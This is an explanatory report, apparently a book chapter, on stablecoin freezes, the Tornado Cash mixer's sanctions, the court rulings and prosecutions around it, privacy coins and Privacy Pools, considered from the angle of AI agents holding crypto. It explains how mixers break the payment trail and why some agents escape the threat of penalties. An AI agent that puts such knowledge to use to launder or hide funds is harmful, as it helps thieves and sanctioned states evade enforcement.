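A mistaken freeze does more harm when money is pooled. THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains, keeps its users' deposits in shared vaults, and issuers have frozen some of them. Anyone can swap stolen tokens through such a vault, as thieves did with much of the Bybit money. The vault's address is then directly linked to a crime, but blocking it also freezes the money of depositors who had nothing to do with the theft. THORChain's defenders say such a freeze punishes bystanders. An investigator might answer that leaving shared vaults alone gives thieves a reliable place to go. Both are right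 about the facts, and an issuer that can block only whole addresses can't separate the stolen money from the depositors' money.

Several holders, including the company Conduit and two Thai businessmen, have sued over freezes they consider wrongful. In an earlier case, filed in New York in 2025, Riverstone Consultancy sued Tether for freezing about $44.7 million of USDT at the request of Bulgarian police. Riverstone argued that the police should have used the formal procedures for legal requests between countries.

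Tether defends its policy by saying that it cooperates with law enforcement and that stolen tokens will be gone if it waits. The Binance theft supports the point about speed, since the thieves got away with 325 million USDT even though the freeze came within an hour. But a police request is only an accusation, and it may come from a country whose police take bribes or pursue political enemies. Circle's stricter policy avoids much of this problem by leaving the decision to a court or a sanctions authority, though it also lets some thieves escape.

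A short emergency freeze that lapses unless a court extends it would partly address both concerns. The expiry would not have helped the attackers at Binance, because investigators could have obtained a court order within days. A holder frozen by mistake would get the money back without suing in a foreign country.

### Freezes that come too late or not at all

Other critics think the issuers do too little. Senate Democrats have criticized Tether over Iran's use of USDT. The analytics company Elliptic reported in January 2026 that Iran's central bank had acquired at least $507 million of USDT. Tether answers such criticism by citing the billions it has frozen and its work with police in dozens of countries.

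The reply is partly fair, because no other issuer has frozen nearly as much, but the total doesn't measure how much illegal money Tether missed. Iran's purchases show that a sanctioned government could collect hundreds of millions of dollars in a token even though its issuer can block any address and anyone can read the ledger. An agent with a few hundred dollars would attract far less attention than a central bank.

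New York's attorney general and several district attorneys complained in early 2026 that the GENIUS Act doesn't make issuers return stolen money to victims, and that issuers profit while it stays frozen. An issuer invests the dollars behind its tokens and keeps the interest, so it earns more the longer a victim waits for repayment. At 4 percent a year, for example, the $823 million that Circle froze after the Binance theft would earn it about $33 million a year. This doesn't show that Circle delays repayment on purpose, and a careful company would want a court to decide who owns the money before paying it out.

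### A rouble token with the same powers

An issuer outside the reach of Western governments may have the same technical powers as Tether but use them to help people evade sanctions. Old Vector, a company registered in Kyrgyzstan, issues A7A5, the rouble token that the exchange Grinex relies on. The United States sanctioned Old Vector in August 2025, and the European Union banned transactions in the token later that year.

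When the United States sanctioned the exchange Grinex, Grinex held most of the A7A5 in existence. The Financial Times reported that the token's operators then destroyed more than $400 million worth of A7A5 in the exchange's wallets and issued the same amount to a new address. Tether uses this procedure to take money from thieves. Here the procedure left the replacement tokens at an address with no direct link on the ledger to the sanctioned one. An American court order to freeze A7A5 would have no effect unless Old Vector chose to obey it.

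Western governments can still sanction exchanges that accept A7A5 and banks that handle its roubles. The token is also a poor substitute for dollars, because few people outside Russian trade want roubles. Its users mostly need to swap it for something else, commonly USDT, which Tether can freeze.

An agent could hold A7A5 in its own wallet, and neither Circle nor Tether could freeze it. But the agent could buy almost nothing with A7A5 over x402. The issuer can also erase the agent's balance at will, and a court would be unlikely to help it recover the money.

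## Can sanctions stop mixers that run without an operator?

Sanctions can't switch off a mixer that runs without an operator, but they can drive away most of its users. When the United States sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, weekly use fell by 72 percent. The program kept running because nobody can turn it off, and an American appeals court later ruled that the government had no power to block it. The law works better on the people around a mixer. Courts have sent developers to prison, and exchanges can refuse coins from a mixer, even if an AI agent holds them.

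### Why the trail exists and how a mixer breaks it

A mixer is a service or smart contract that pools many users' funds to hide which deposit paid for which withdrawal. If an agent's owner buys 1 ether at an exchange and sends it directly from the exchange to the agent, the ledger links the exchange's address to the agent's, so an investigator can ask the exchange for the owner's name.

Tornado Cash, on Ethereum, has pools for fixed amounts, such as 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether. A user deposits 1 ether in the 1-ether pool and later withdraws 1 ether to a new address. If 1,000 deposits are waiting in the pool, any of them could be the source of that withdrawal. The amounts are fixed because an observer could easily match an unusual deposit, such as 1.37 ether, with a withdrawal of the same amount.

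The contract must pay only people who made a deposit, without learning which deposit was theirs. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else:

1. The depositor's software picks two secret random numbers, *k* and *r*, and computes *C* = *H*(*k*, *r*), where *H* is a hash function. The contract adds *C* to a public list.
2. To withdraw, the software publishes *H*(*k*) with a proof of this statement: "I know a *k* and an *r* that produce one of the entries on the list, and this is *H* of the same *k*."
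3. The contract checks the proof and checks that nobody has used this *H*(*k*) before. It then records *H*(*k*) and pays out.

Nobody can work out which *C* belongs to a given *H*(*k*) without the secret numbers. Like the nonce in an x402 payment, *H*(*k*) prevents reuse, so one deposit can't be withdrawn twice.

A mixer such as Tornado Cash hides who put the money in, but anyone can see on the ledger that the recipient's coins came from the mixer.

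### Mixers with somebody in charge

Early mixers were businesses. Customers sent bitcoin to the operator, who sent back different bitcoin and kept a fee. The operator could steal the money, keep records or refuse a customer, and the police could arrest the operator.

Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, a mixer of this kind, and a judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison in 2024. A federal appeals court has since upheld his conviction, finding the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. In 2020 the Treasury's FinCEN bureau fined the owner of another mixer $60 million, and in May 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned a third, Blender.io.

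The developers of Tornado Cash uploaded its contracts in 2019 and at first kept the power to change them. They gave up that power over the pools in 2020, around a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, are now immutable, which means that nobody can alter or remove them. People do still control other parts of the system:

| Part | Who controls it | Could they refuse a user? |
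|---|---|---|
| The pools | Nobody | No |
| The website | Whoever hosts it | Yes, but the code is public and others can host a copy |
| Relayers, which submit withdrawals and pay the gas for a fee | Independent operators | Yes, but a user can choose another relayer or none |
| Optional features | Holders of a token called TORN, who can vote | Not from the pools |
| Ethereum itself | Thousands of operators | Each can leave a transaction out, and another can put it in |

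### What the Treasury did in 2022

OFAC added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list on August 8, 2022. The announcement, U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), put the amount laundered since 2019 at more than $7 billion. It named three thefts: $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group, more than $96 million from the Harmony bridge, and at least $7.8 million from the Nomad bridge. (A bridge moves coins between blockchains.)

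The three sums total about $559 million, or 8 percent of the $7 billion. The $7 billion seems to be roughly everything that had passed through the mixer, including money from people who had done nothing wrong.

The designation covered the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, and barred Americans from dealing with any of them. Three months later, OFAC replaced the designation with one that listed 53 Ethereum addresses. Users with money in the pools could apply to OFAC for a license to withdraw it.

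A smart contract can't refuse to send money to somebody, so people can receive money from a mixer without asking for it. Jerry Brito, who then ran the cryptocurrency think tank Coin Center, told Fortune (2022) that anyone who received a few dollars this way would presumably be in "technical violation". Pranksters did send small amounts of ether from Tornado Cash to celebrities that month. OFAC said it wouldn't prioritize such cases.

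### Why the appeals court said no

Six users of Tornado Cash sued. They lost in a federal trial court in Texas in August 2023 but won on appeal on November 26, 2024.

The case depended on the meaning of "property" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Fifth Circuit held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership includes some power to keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, so the court found that they are not property. The judges noted that even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money under the sanctions.

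The Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The Fifth Circuit held that the pools were neither. It reasoned that a contract needs at least two parties, and an immutable program has nobody on the other side. The trial court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but the Fifth Circuit replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. The judges thought the word "services" implied human effort, and they classed the pools as a tool that people use.

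This reading of the word "property" is convincing, but it gives developers an odd incentive to give up any emergency switch, because a mixer is easier to sanction if its makers keep one. The judges acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of uncontrollable technology falling outside the law, but left the problem to Congress.

The ruling is also narrow. It covers only immutable contracts, and the judges did not decide whether the group behind Tornado Cash is an "entity" that OFAC can sanction. The law firm BCLP points out that many groups running decentralized services keep some control over them, so the court's reasoning would probably not protect those groups. The decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

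### The delisting

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, and notified the trial court that month (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025). It cited a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025). The delisting went further than the appeals court required. It covered the website as well as the contracts, according to the industry group DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

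The Treasury then argued that the lawsuit was moot because the users had already received everything they were entitled to. The law firm Paul Hastings reports that the users objected, saying OFAC couldn't avoid a judgment this way. A dismissal would have left OFAC free to list the contracts again. In April 2025 the trial judge ruled the designation unlawful and barred OFAC from enforcing it.

The official notice from OFAC (2025) keeps one person on the sanctions list, with his property blocked. The DeFi Education Fund identifies him as Roman Semenov, one of the mixer's developers. The Treasury can still sanction a person who built a mixer, because a person can own property.

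### How much the sanctions changed

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere collected every deposit and withdrawal in Tornado Cash's ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared the periods before and after the sanctions (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024, *Regulating Decentralized Systems*).

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
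| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |

The number of new addresses using the mixer also dropped and stayed low. The total value of the TORN token had been rising until the day before, then fell by about 60 percent within days, so traders apparently didn't expect the sanctions.

Activity fell right after the announcement, which points to the sanctions, though a before-and-after comparison can also pick up other events, such as the long slump in the cryptocurrency market at the time. Brownworth and colleagues suggest that activity dropped because the main websites went offline and some exchanges began blocking transactions that involved the listed addresses, both of which were decisions by people or companies with something to lose.

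After a rush of withdrawals, the pools' balances grew through 2023, and all but the 100-ether pool held more on average than before the sanctions. The earlier average was easy to exceed because it includes months when the pools were new and nearly empty. But the researchers also found balances near or above their previous peaks, and they conclude that the mixer could still function.

The fall in traffic made large sums harder to hide. A thief who wants to move 10,000 ether through the 100-ether pool has to make 100 deposits. In a week when everyone else makes 307 across all the pools, those would be about a quarter of the total, and investigators would have a good chance of spotting the pattern. A single deposit of 1 ether would stand out no more than before, so the sanctions probably hindered big thieves more than people funding small agents.

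### Did Ethereum's operators refuse?

On Ethereum, specialists called builders usually assemble the blocks, and the operator whose turn it is, called the proposer, picks one. A builder worried about legal trouble can leave out Tornado Cash transactions. A proposer usually can't see a block's contents before choosing it, but can avoid builders known to include such transactions.

Brownworth and colleagues studied twelve large builders who made about 79 percent of the blocks. They found no sign that builders as a group were excluding the mixer's transactions, and the weekly share of blocks containing them generally rose. Some large builders began refusing them after the trial court sided with OFAC in August 2023. Two builders then made more than half of the blocks that contained the mixer's transactions.

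The researchers call this fragile because pressure on two companies could have removed most of the remaining supply. But partial refusal only delays a transaction. If a fraction *p* of blocks exclude it, it waits for 1/(1 − *p*) blocks on average, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. The average wait is two minutes if 90 percent refuse and twenty minutes if 99 percent do, which someone trying to hide money can tolerate. To stop the transaction, a majority would also have to reject other people's blocks that contained it, and the researchers saw no sign that the wider network was doing this.

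Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees than other blocks, so builders weren't including the transactions for the money. Brownworth and colleagues infer that the builders had philosophical motives. A simpler explanation is that these builders never set up a filter.

The data end fifteen months before the delisting, so they can't show the effect of lifting the sanctions. Use was already growing while the sanctions were in force. The data company Flipside Crypto counted about $1.9 billion of deposits in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023, though part of that increase came from a higher ether price.

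Thieves also moved between mixers as governments closed them. In November 2023 OFAC sanctioned Sinbad, a mixer with an operator, and police in several countries seized its website. In March 2024 the analytics company Elliptic reported that the Lazarus Group was using Tornado Cash again, while it was still under sanctions. The sanctions on this immutable mixer didn't deter the hackers, who were already under sanctions themselves, but police could shut Sinbad down.

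### Prosecuting the people who wrote the code

Governments can also prosecute a mixer's developers. The cases below concern mixers whose developers never held users' money. They stood as follows at the end of 2025:

| Defendant | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alexey Pertsev | Tornado Cash | A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months. He appealed, and left prison under electronic monitoring in February 2025. |
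| Roman Storm | Tornado Cash | A New York jury convicted him on one count of three in August 2025 and couldn't agree on the other two. He asked the judge to overturn the verdict. |
| Roman Semenov | Tornado Cash | American prosecutors charged him in 2023 but haven't arrested him. |
| Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill | Samourai Wallet | They pleaded guilty in July 2025 and received five years and four years. Rodriguez went to prison in December, when President Trump said he would look at a pardon. |

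The Dutch court treated immutability differently than the American appeals court did. Pertsev's lawyers argued that he couldn't have stopped criminals from using the pools. The judges answered that he and his partners had chosen to build something they couldn't control, and that he should have built in a way to act against abuse if he wanted one. The rulings don't contradict each other, because the American case was about whether the government can block a program, while the Dutch case was about whether Pertsev was guilty. Together they mean that a program's authors can be convicted even when the government can't block the program itself.

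The jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run a money transmitting business that handled funds he knew to be criminal, a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. It didn't reach a verdict on the money laundering or sanctions charges. Prosecutors told the jury that Storm and his partners ran a profitable service, with a website they controlled and a token they sold, and knew that hackers were using it. The defense said that he wrote software and had no way to block a user. The split verdict leaves it unclear which parts of the defense's argument persuaded jurors.

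Samourai Wallet falls between Bitcoin Fog and Tornado Cash because it never held its users' money but did depend on a company server. Users kept their own keys, and the server arranged joint transactions that combined their bitcoin payments. The service stopped when the authorities seized the server in April 2024. Defense lawyers later learned that, before the charges, FinCEN officials had told prosecutors that a business without custody of users' money probably didn't count as a money transmitter under FinCEN's guidance. The founders pleaded guilty anyway, so no appeals court has ruled on that question in their case.

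### A softer American policy

In April 2025, while these cases were running, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for what their users do or for unwitting breaches of regulations. Fifteen days after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said the department wouldn't bring new charges like the one Storm was convicted of against developers of truly decentralized software that never takes custody of users' assets.

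This policy gives developers limited protection, because a later administration can drop it. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so an administration that takes office in January 2029 could charge somebody over a mixer released in 2026. Changing the law would give firmer protection. The CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, includes a section to protect developers who don't control customers' funds.

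Rules for financial firms have loosened too. In 2023 FinCEN proposed to declare mixing a class of transactions "of primary money laundering concern", which would have required banks and exchanges to report customers' dealings with foreign mixers. FinCEN (2026) withdrew the proposal on October 5, citing the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. It also dropped a 2020 plan to require extra records and reports on transfers to self-held wallets, according to Pape (2026) in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*. American exchanges must still report transactions they find suspicious, but no special rule requires them to report coins because they came from a mixer.

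### An agent isn't afraid of prison

Sanctions work by threatening people with penalties. A website host takes down a page because it could face a fine, and an exchange blocks an address because it could lose its license. An AI agent has no license and can't go to prison. Its developer may have trained the model to refuse illegal transactions, but another developer can leave that training out.

Many agents have an owner who can be punished. If OFAC lists a mixer and an American's agent uses it, the American can be liable even if they didn't intend it, just as a company can. This gives the owner a reason to keep the agent away from listed addresses. The threat of liability does nothing to stop an agent whose owner is unknown, lives beyond the reach of American courts or has given up control.

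For those agents, the threat has to deter the people and companies they deal with. Suppose an agent receives 0.1 ether from a Tornado Cash pool, worth 200 dollars if ether sells for 2,000. It swaps the ether for USDC and tries to buy data over x402. If the seller uses Coinbase's facilitator, Coinbase may decline the payment, and a data center or worker the agent pays may have trouble depositing the money at an exchange. The Treasury's 2022 announcement advised cryptocurrency firms to treat mixers in general as high-risk, and firms can keep doing so even if a particular mixer isn't on the sanctions list.

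Screening software can identify every withdrawal from an immutable mixer because its contracts stay at the same public addresses forever. The operator of an ordinary mixer can keep changing addresses, which may be why Chainalysis had labeled only a quarter of the sampled addresses at BestMixer. Anyone can copy Tornado Cash's code to new, unlabeled addresses, but a new pool starts out empty, and a mixer with few deposits does little to hide where money came from. Brito predicted in 2022 that somebody would rerelease the code and that users would be slow to deposit money in the new version.

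The mark weakens as the money changes hands, though. Suppose a seller earns 1,000 dollars from many buyers, including 5 dollars from the agent. Half a percent of the seller's money is then one step removed from a mixer. An exchange that refused deposits for so little would have to turn away many ordinary customers. Marks are a good defense against a thief who has to cash out millions, but not against an agent that spends a few dollars a day with many sellers.

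While Tornado Cash was on the US sanctions list, an American firm that accepted coins from it risked a penalty. Since the delisting, refusing them has mostly been a business decision, and a firm that sees profit in customers who use the mixer can take them with less risk. However, the Treasury warned that Americans "should exercise caution" with transactions that might benefit North Korea or other hackers, as WorldECR (2025) reports.

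A mixer also weakens identity checks at exchanges. If an agent's coins passed through a pool with 1,000 deposits, the exchange still has its customer records, but an investigator has up to 1,000 buyers to consider and no proof of which one funded the agent.

### Privacy coins

Some cryptocurrencies hide payments without a separate mixer. The best known is Monero. When someone spends a Monero coin, the ledger lists sixteen possible coins and a signature proving that the spender owns one of them, without showing which. Monero also hides the amount and gives the recipient a fresh address for every payment. Zcash users can choose between public payments and payments hidden with zero-knowledge proofs, which are related to those Tornado Cash uses.

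OFAC would have even less to sanction with Monero. It could list Tornado Cash's contract addresses, but Monero builds the hiding into every payment, so there is no separate mixer to list. Screening software can't mark coins by their history because the ledger doesn't show it.

Governments and companies therefore restrict where people can buy and sell the coin. Binance stopped trading Monero in February 2024, as have several other exchanges, and EU law will bar exchanges from handling such coins starting in July 2027. An agent paid in Monero could hold it without anyone else being able to freeze or seize it, but would find few sellers who accept it. Once the agent swapped the Monero for USDC, its payments would be public again and Circle could freeze the money.

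### Privacy and crime in the same pool

The six people who sued had ordinary reasons for using Tornado Cash. Tyler Almeida wanted to donate to Ukraine without making himself a target for Russian hackers. Kevin Vitale learned that somebody had linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. Companies would want this privacy for their agents too, because a competitor who identifies an agent's wallet address can see every data seller it pays and how often.

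The case for enforcement is that criminals also use mixers, and every honest deposit makes them harder to find, even if the depositor doesn't intend it. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the Treasury, but it cited figures showing that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 was tied to money laundering. North Korea put more than 65 percent of its stolen cryptocurrency through mixers in 2021, up from 21 percent in 2019, and spends the proceeds on nuclear weapons and missiles.

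If those figures are right, about three quarters of the money was not tied to laundering, though the true share is probably lower because labels miss a lot of crime. Both sides can therefore cite the same pool as evidence, since closing it will hurt lawful users and leaving it alone will hurt victims of crime.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, and four coauthors proposed a compromise called Privacy Pools in 2023, and a working version opened on Ethereum in 2025. Each withdrawal includes an extra proof that the money came from a list of deposits that excludes those linked to known thefts. If 900 of 1,000 deposits are on the list, an honest user's withdrawal could have come from any of the 900, and an exchange can see that it didn't come from the other 100. A thief can still get through if nobody has noticed the theft when the list is compiled. Somebody also has to compile the list,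 and whoever does has much of the power to refuse users that Tornado Cash's developers gave up.
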